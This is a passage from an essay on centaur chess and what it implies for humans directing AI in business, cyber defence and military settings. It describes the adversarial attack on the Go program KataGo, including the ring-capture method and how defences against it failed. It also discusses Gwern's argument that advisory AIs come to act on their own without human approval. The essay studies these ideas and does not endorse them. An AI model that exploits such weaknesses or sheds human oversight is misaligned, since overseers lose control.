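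AlphaZero then brought the claim to a new audience. On Marginal Revolution in 2018, Cowen called cooperation between people and machines in chess "a loser right now". The writer Sam Harris told Eliezer Yudkowsky in an interview that teams might remain better "for the next fifteen days or so", after which people would only add noise. Neither cited a game that a team had played against AlphaZero or an equally strong engine.

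Later accounts often give the "centaur era" an end date:

| Account | When the teams' advantage ended | Evidence given for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Revolution, 2013 | Perhaps 2013 or 2014, in 90-minute games | A forum discussion |
| Business Insider | About then, or soon afterwards | Cowen's post |
| Gwern, 2018 | After "barely a decade" | None |
| *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* | About 2015 | None |

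Another page on the last entry's website gives 2014 instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used chess to predict that a similar phase of human-machine teamwork in software engineering may be very brief. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, human-engine teams could beat engines "15 to 20 years ago", but machines have since surpassed them entirely. The summary gives no source for the chess history.

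The tournament results don't support a single date for the human contribution reaching zero. Human control had stopped giving a visible advantage in qualifying by 2007, yet the teams still had a small, statistically uncertain lead in 2014. The last large tournament took place in 2017, only a year before Gwern wrote in December 2018 that the tournaments had stopped "a while ago". No date can be given for correspondence chess, because its finals have had no openly unattended engine for comparison.

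Claims about the start of the era have a similar problem. *The Rise and Fall*, from the same website, says the León events proved that teams could reach a level neither partner could reach alone. But in the 1998 match, at least, no team played against Fritz running on its own, so the match couldn't show that a team was stronger than the engine.

### The nearest things to a test

Arno Nickel played correspondence games against engines twice, shortly before the freestyle tournaments began. Fihankra Chess Collective (2004) reports that he started a match on 1 October 2003 against six leading programs, among them Fritz 8, Junior 8 and Shredder 7.04. The organisers named the programs after planets so that he couldn't prepare for a particular engine. According to ICCF Amici, he had computer help and still lost overall. Late in the match Nickel expected to lose by 3.5–2.5 or 4–2, and explained that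 he had about 25 other correspondence games and a full-time job. He also described his opponents as highly motivated engine operators with powerful equipment, so the programs had some human direction.

Nickel did better against Hydra. In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Lutzenberger reports that Nickel won two games against an earlier version of the machine over six months, and Nickel's Chessgames profile, *Arno Nickel*, gives the final score as 2.5–0.5. If he lost the planets match by either score he expected, he took 4.5 or 5 points from nine games in all. He therefore roughly broke even against engines at correspondence pace, even in the years when human-engine teams had their best reputation. Nine games on unequal hardware can't support a broader conclusion.

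A faster match from 2014 is even less informative. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* previewed four games between Stockfish 5, rated 3290, and a grandmaster helped by a 2008 version of Rybka rated about 3050. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Stockfish won. In *GM and Rybka vs. Stockfish*, a reader of rcmaddox blamed both the human and the older engine, but the ratings alone predict a heavy defeat. Rybka by itself would be expected to score 0.8 points out of four, and a human who added 100 Elo points would raise that only to about 1.2.

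The closest modern attempt is a single game from February 2021. Kaan played White with help from several engines, at roughly a move a day. MonteCarlo, another forum member, ran the opposing engine, apparently Stockfish, and let it choose every move. The engine had at most two hours per move, started afresh each time, and did not calculate during Kaan's turn.

Kaan chose the Catalan, an opening he had analysed two or three years earlier, and predicted that the engine wouldn't find his analysis in two hours. He offered a draw by move 16. *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine* (Simon, 2021) reports that MonteCarlo accepted provisionally, but told Kaan that the engine had no tablebases and invited him to try to exploit this. Kaan played on, saw no way to reach an ending with an extra pawn, and offered a draw again on move 20. He admitted that the engine had played strongly enough and was surprised at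 how little it seemed to need an opening book.

The game is evidence against the idea that preparation easily beats an unattended engine, though Kaan didn't claim to be an exceptional player and his computer was the slower of the two. The engine also had handicaps. Milos, another forum member, objected that correspondence players have 50 days for ten moves. At two hours a move, one machine could play 60 such games at once. He expected Stockfish to be virtually unbeatable with a good opening book, a fast machine and a day for each move.

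### The missing experiment

One participant in the debate over cyborg periods suggested testing Edwards's setup against an untouched engine operated by a novice. No one seems to have run this test on a useful scale with current engines. A good version would enter an unattended engine against players of world championship standard, with the same hardware for both sides. An expert would choose the engine's settings beforehand, so that a team couldn't win merely by configuring its engine better.

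The games would also need unbalanced openings, each played twice with the sides reversed. Suppose the openings are difficult enough that half of these pairs produce a winner. If the teams win three-quarters of the decided pairs, a lead of about 44 Elo points, the difference reaches two standard errors after 28 pairs, or 56 games. If they win 60%, a lead of 17 points, it would take 196 pairs, which 25 players could supply by playing 16 games each. A four-in-five chance of detecting either lead would require about twice as many games.

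Imposed openings remove much of what Edwards says he contributes, so in half the trial the organisers could let the human study how the engine handles a list of equally unbalanced openings and then choose one. Comparing the halves would show whether choosing the kind of position helps against an engine. Recording which moves were entered by mistake would keep typing errors from being counted as bad judgement.

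If the teams came out ahead, the organisers could repeat the games with the engine given two and then ten times as much computing power, to find out how much extra hardware it needs to make up for the lack of a human. Equal hardware would be the hardest condition to enforce, since people play from home and could consult another machine. Time is less of a problem, because at a day per move for each side, a game of 42 moves, the average in the 32nd final, would take about three months.

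## What chess implies for human direction of AI in other contests

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards predicts that accountants, doctors, lawyers and even taxi drivers will find their professions under stress within a decade. He describes correspondence chess as the "canary in the coal mine" and expects other fields to follow soon after engines make it irrelevant. Applied to rival companies, hackers or armies, the argument from chess has four steps:

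1. As engines improved, human input to the choice of moves lost its value.
2. The same will happen in other contests as AI improves.
3. Competitors who keep humans deciding will then lose to those who don't.
4. Humans therefore can't keep directing AI in competitive settings.

The chess record only partly supports the first step. The human's value in choosing moves has become too small to measure, but nobody has shown that it is zero. The third step mostly depends on the stronger claim that the human makes the team worse. Keeping a human who adds nothing costs a competitor an extra salary but doesn't weaken its play. The fourth step equates human direction with choosing moves, but direction also includes configuring the system and setting its aims and limits.

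### Teams and their better member outside chess

The best evidence on the second step comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

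| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

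On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. They fell furthest short where the AI was the stronger member. Two experiments with the same design show the difference. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

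Choosing a chess move today resembles the hotel-review task. The engine is much stronger than the person, but the person makes the final decision, as people did in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. However, many of the participants in those studies were crowdworkers or students, whereas Nielsen knew Rybka's habits from long experience and could check an idea with the engine before playing it. The average result is therefore weak evidence of how an expert with time to check would perform.

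The finding also has statistical weaknesses. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Comparing a team with whichever member scored higher also tilts the result slightly against the team, because the higher score is partly luck. If a person and an AI are both right 70% of the time, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of the two scores will average about 71%. This bias almost disappears when one member is far ahead, so it can't explain much of the loss in cases like chess.

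A newer analysis found the same pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

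Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Still, it suggests that chess may be a poor guide in one respect. A chess engine can choose every move itself, so no part of move choice requires a human. A doctor's or a programmer's job contains many tasks, and AI may be far ahead on one and behind on another. Ciancarini and Pareschi use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between tasks where a team beats its stronger member and tasks where it doesn't. The boundary moves as AI improves, and chess suggests which way it will move but not how fast.

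*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. This was true even for examples unlike those the AI trained on, where people often expect to keep an advantage.

Dario Amodei applied the second step when he compared software engineering with centaur chess. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), he thought AI systems might outpace the best human-led teams within only a few years. Chess is little help in predicting the timing, because even in hindsight nobody can say when its centaur phase ended.

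Software also differs from chess in that people still have decisions to make once AI does the work better. Someone has to decide what a program is for, and whether a version that runs faster but collects more personal data is acceptable. If Amodei is right, engineers will no longer add value by writing and checking code, just as grandmasters no longer add value by choosing moves, but their employers could still decide what to build.

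### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

An AI that is far stronger than any human on average can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example from the board game Go. It describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned by playing against KataGo and could query its neural network. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

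The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best humans, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

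These games show that a person can improve on some decisions of a system that is stronger overall. They are weaker evidence for keeping a human in the contest, because a program found the weakness and could exploit it without Pelrine. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of its many users had exploited the flaw before. Pelrine's wins are closer to what Ciancarini and Pareschi call diachronic coupling, in which a machine first teaches a person something and the person later decides alone. Their example is an experiment in which four elite grandmasters improved after studying ideas extracted from AlphaZero.

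A person could also use the knowledge in defence, by watching KataGo's games and stepping in when a ring begins to form. Suppose that this supervision loses one point per 100 ordinary games, because the person sometimes interferes wrongly, but raises KataGo's score against attackers from 3% to 90%. Supervision then improves KataGo's overall score if more than one opponent in 88 uses the attack. The figures for supervision are invented, but they show how a person who slightly weakens a system in ordinary games can still improve its results when some opponents look for its worst mistakes. However, the person has to know what to look for, which nobody did before 2022.

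KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the attack already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the defended program at the same search setting as before, using a slightly different version of the attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The attackers beat all three, even when the program ran 65,536 searches per move, 16 times as many as in the earlier tests.

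| Defence | Games won by a new attacker at 65,536 searches per move |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker beat the program from the second row in 81% of games at 512 searches per move, but in 4% at 4,096. Human experts could copy several of the new attacks, with limits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows Pelrine beating a defended KataGo network in March 2024 at its lowest search setting. It also describes an attack that is hard for people to learn and needs more precision as the program searches more.

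The defences failed partly because the attack has so many forms. KataGo's developer wrote in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a LessWrong post about the research, that the number of different ring positions is combinatorially large. A program that learns to handle one size or shape may still misjudge another. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so a current one may do better.

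Chess players have exploited engines in a similar way, as Hradecky did when he steered a drawn ending towards a position that Fritz 8 misjudged. But deeper search made the Go attack on KataGo less effective, and Stockfish relies heavily on deep search. The attack's success therefore doesn't show that top chess engines have a comparable weakness.

### Days per move and seconds per decision

A correspondence chess player has days to think about each move, but many other contests require much faster decisions. The table shows how much of the available time a person would use by spending 30 seconds checking each decision.

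| Setting | Time per decision | Share used by a 30-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence final | 5 days | 0.007% |
| Freestyle game of 60 moves | 75 seconds | 40% |
| Missile defence with 20 seconds' warning (invented example) | 20 seconds | More than all of it |

In *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, used human-engine chess as a model for weapons. He argued that armed forces don't have to choose between humans and automation, because a combined system can draw on the strengths of both. He described three roles for the person: an essential operator who helps the weapon work, a moral agent who judges whether using force is right, and a fail-safe who can step in when the system malfunctions or circumstances change.

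Chess mainly tests the first role, the essential operator. A chess move raises no question about whether force is justified, and a bad one loses only the game. Even if evidence from engines showed that the essential operator had become useless, Scharre's other two reasons for having a person would remain.

Scharre accepted that the model fails when a fight is too fast for people to react, or when a machine loses contact with its operator. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could shoot at incoming missiles or rockets on their own while a person supervised. People decide beforehand when to switch such a system on and what it may fire at. They no longer choose individual "moves", but they keep much of the other two kinds of direction.

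Air combat is nearly as fast. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated close-range fights. The match did not test how a pilot would do by deciding only whether to fight and letting the program fly.

In cyber defence, blocking an attack in progress may take seconds, while finding and repairing a flaw in a program can take hours. At the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven automated systems searched software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, and they submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes. A person could review one repair in that time, but the number of repairs can be as much of an obstacle as their speed. If a system proposes 60 repairs an hour and each takes ten minutes to review, ten people would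 have to review without a break to keep up. By comparison, a correspondence chess player with 16 games at five days a move has about three moves a day to approve.

The Cyber Challenge can't show what a human adds, because people built and configured the systems but were barred from intervening once they started. Two other hacking contests in 2025 ranked AI teams against human ones. *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the AI entries reached the top 5% in a contest with about 400 teams and the top 10% in one with about 8,000. These rankings show that AI could beat most human teams, but not whether the same AI would have placed higher or lower with a person choosing its targets. As in chess, finding out would require entering the same system both with and without a person.

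The case for human-AI teams in military planning has a similar gap. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, want to pair AI with human judgement in wargames, where people make decisions in a simulated conflict. They expect such teams to decide faster and to consider plans that people would overlook. But they regard winning a game as only a first step towards showing that an AI can usefully advise a commander. Real operations have many more possible starting situations and courses of action than competitive games, which have fixed rules and known variables.

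That difference doesn't clearly favour the human. Black and Darken say that planners need intuition early on to narrow down the options, but that it can fail in problems with many players and complex weapons. A more complicated contest gives people more chances to notice something the AI has missed, but also to misunderstand what it has found.

### What the rules of chess settle in advance

The rules of chess define a win and the legal moves, so nobody on a human-engine team has to decide what the team is trying to achieve or what it must never do. The record of these teams therefore doesn't show what happens when a person makes those decisions well or badly.

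Players make some choices that resemble setting an aim, such as Edwards's decision to play for draws with Black and wins with White. But this decision was a means to a high tournament score, and a program that knew the standings and prizes could have made it. The same is true of many aims in business and war, such as entering a particular market or holding a particular bridge. If AI becomes better at planning, humans may no longer add value by setting these intermediate aims, just as they no longer do by choosing chess moves.

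Final aims are different because they determine what counts as winning, so winning more often doesn't show that they were chosen well. For example, a company has to decide how much profit to give up for its customers' safety, and a government has to decide what it is willing to fight for.

Keeping humans in charge is also difficult because the limits they set can put a competitor at a disadvantage, even when those limits are wise. A company that won't deceive customers may lose sales to one that will, however well its AI works within that limit. This doesn't happen in chess, because both sides follow the same rules and neither can gain by allowing its engine an illegal move. In other contests, the strongest pressure against human direction may therefore come from competitors who accept fewer limits, rather than from the human's lack of skill.

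Chess also guarantees each player the right to resign. Correspondence players have full control over that decision even if they add almost nothing to the moves, and no engine could prevent Bock's mass resignation in the 32nd correspondence final. However, resigning a chess game harms nobody else. A commander or a company may find it much harder to switch off a system that is protecting them from a rival.

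A person who approves every move an engine recommends controls very little. Their approval is formally required, but the game would be the same without it. A person has real control only if they can recognise a bad recommendation, have time to do so and are free to refuse it.

Even then, reviewing individual actions may be an inefficient way to exercise control. Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer catches two of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 20 of the useful ones. This review is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than ten times as much harm as a useful one does good. In chess, where only the result of the game counts, such a reviewer would usually worsen the team's results. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such human intervention an "asymmetric error channel". In medicine or war, a single harmful action can easily do ten times as much harm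 as a useful one does good, or far more. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that including people who lower average accuracy may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

A person can often prevent more harm by setting a rule in advance. An instruction never to fire at a certain type of building applies to all 1,000 recommendations, however fast the system makes them, without anyone reviewing them. The instruction works only if the system recognises such buildings and follows the rule, so someone has to test both beforehand.

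### AI services and the pressure to remove the human

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made the fullest case that people can direct AI systems much more capable than themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. One service might design a product, another might look for flaws in the design, and a third might estimate its effects. People would set the objectives and choose among the plans. Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow AI development much, because people don't have to approve every technical step.

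The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any human, yet it only receives a position and a time limit, returns a move and stops. This shows that superhuman ability in a task doesn't require goals beyond that task, at least when the task is as narrow as chess.

Gwern, who predicted that humans would become a liability in freestyle chess, made the main counterargument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), three years before Drexler's report. He argued that an AI that only gives advice will lose to one that acts, because waiting for a human is slow and the human's decision may be worse. An AI that acts can also choose what to learn and how to use its computing time, which should make it more capable. Anyone who wants to win therefore has a reason to turn an adviser into an agent, even if everyone would be safer if AIs only gave advice.

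Freestyle chess gives Gwern's argument some support, since many entrants chose to let an engine play by itself. But people still had a role in the contest, because they picked and configured the engines.

The disagreement between Drexler and Gwern depends partly on how often people need to step in. If a person can set the objectives once a month while the services work by themselves, oversight takes little time, and a rival gains little by doing without it. But if the situation changes every hour and each change raises a new question about aims or limits, the delays add up. Chess can't show which case is more common, because the aim never changes during a game.

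The value of human direction also depends on whether people can judge plans they couldn't have made themselves. Drexler proposes having AI services check one another, much as ZackS compared Shredder's evaluations with Fritz's. This works when the services make different mistakes. In Go, people used the ring attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs, so checking one program against another might not have revealed the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the programs share this weakness because they learn by playing against themselves. Services trained by the same method may therefore make the same mistakes.

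The third step also depends on how much a small disadvantage matters. In correspondence chess it matters very little, because nearly every game is drawn and each new one starts level. Many contests don't restart from an equal position, so a small disadvantage could build up and decide the outcome. If two companies start at the same size and one grows 1% faster each month because it never waits for human approval, it will be 2.7 times as large as the other after 100 months.

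### Agreeing to keep humans involved

Competition removes humans only where the rules allow it. Some correspondence organisers forbid engines, and grandmasters still play each other without computers even though a phone could beat them. Engines made human players unnecessary for strong chess decades ago, but people kept human chess because they wanted it and could agree on rules. Organisers can enforce these rules by searching players in a tournament hall or comparing a suspect's moves with an engine's.

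Governments have no referee above them, but they can make agreements with each other. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

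A person can be involved in a decision without having much control over it. An officer who approves every target within two seconds is involved, but may have no more influence on the outcome than a chess player who copies every engine move. An officer who sets the permitted targets, the area and the time limit before an automated defence starts has more control, even though nobody approves each shot. Bessent's wording could allow the first arrangement and forbid the second.

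Either government would also struggle to check what the other was doing. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person chose the target, approved it without looking or only switched the system on. Orders that set targets and time limits in advance at least leave records, which the two sides could agree to show inspectors. Inspectors would need much closer access to check that a weapon's software obeys those orders, and neither government is likely to grant that easily.
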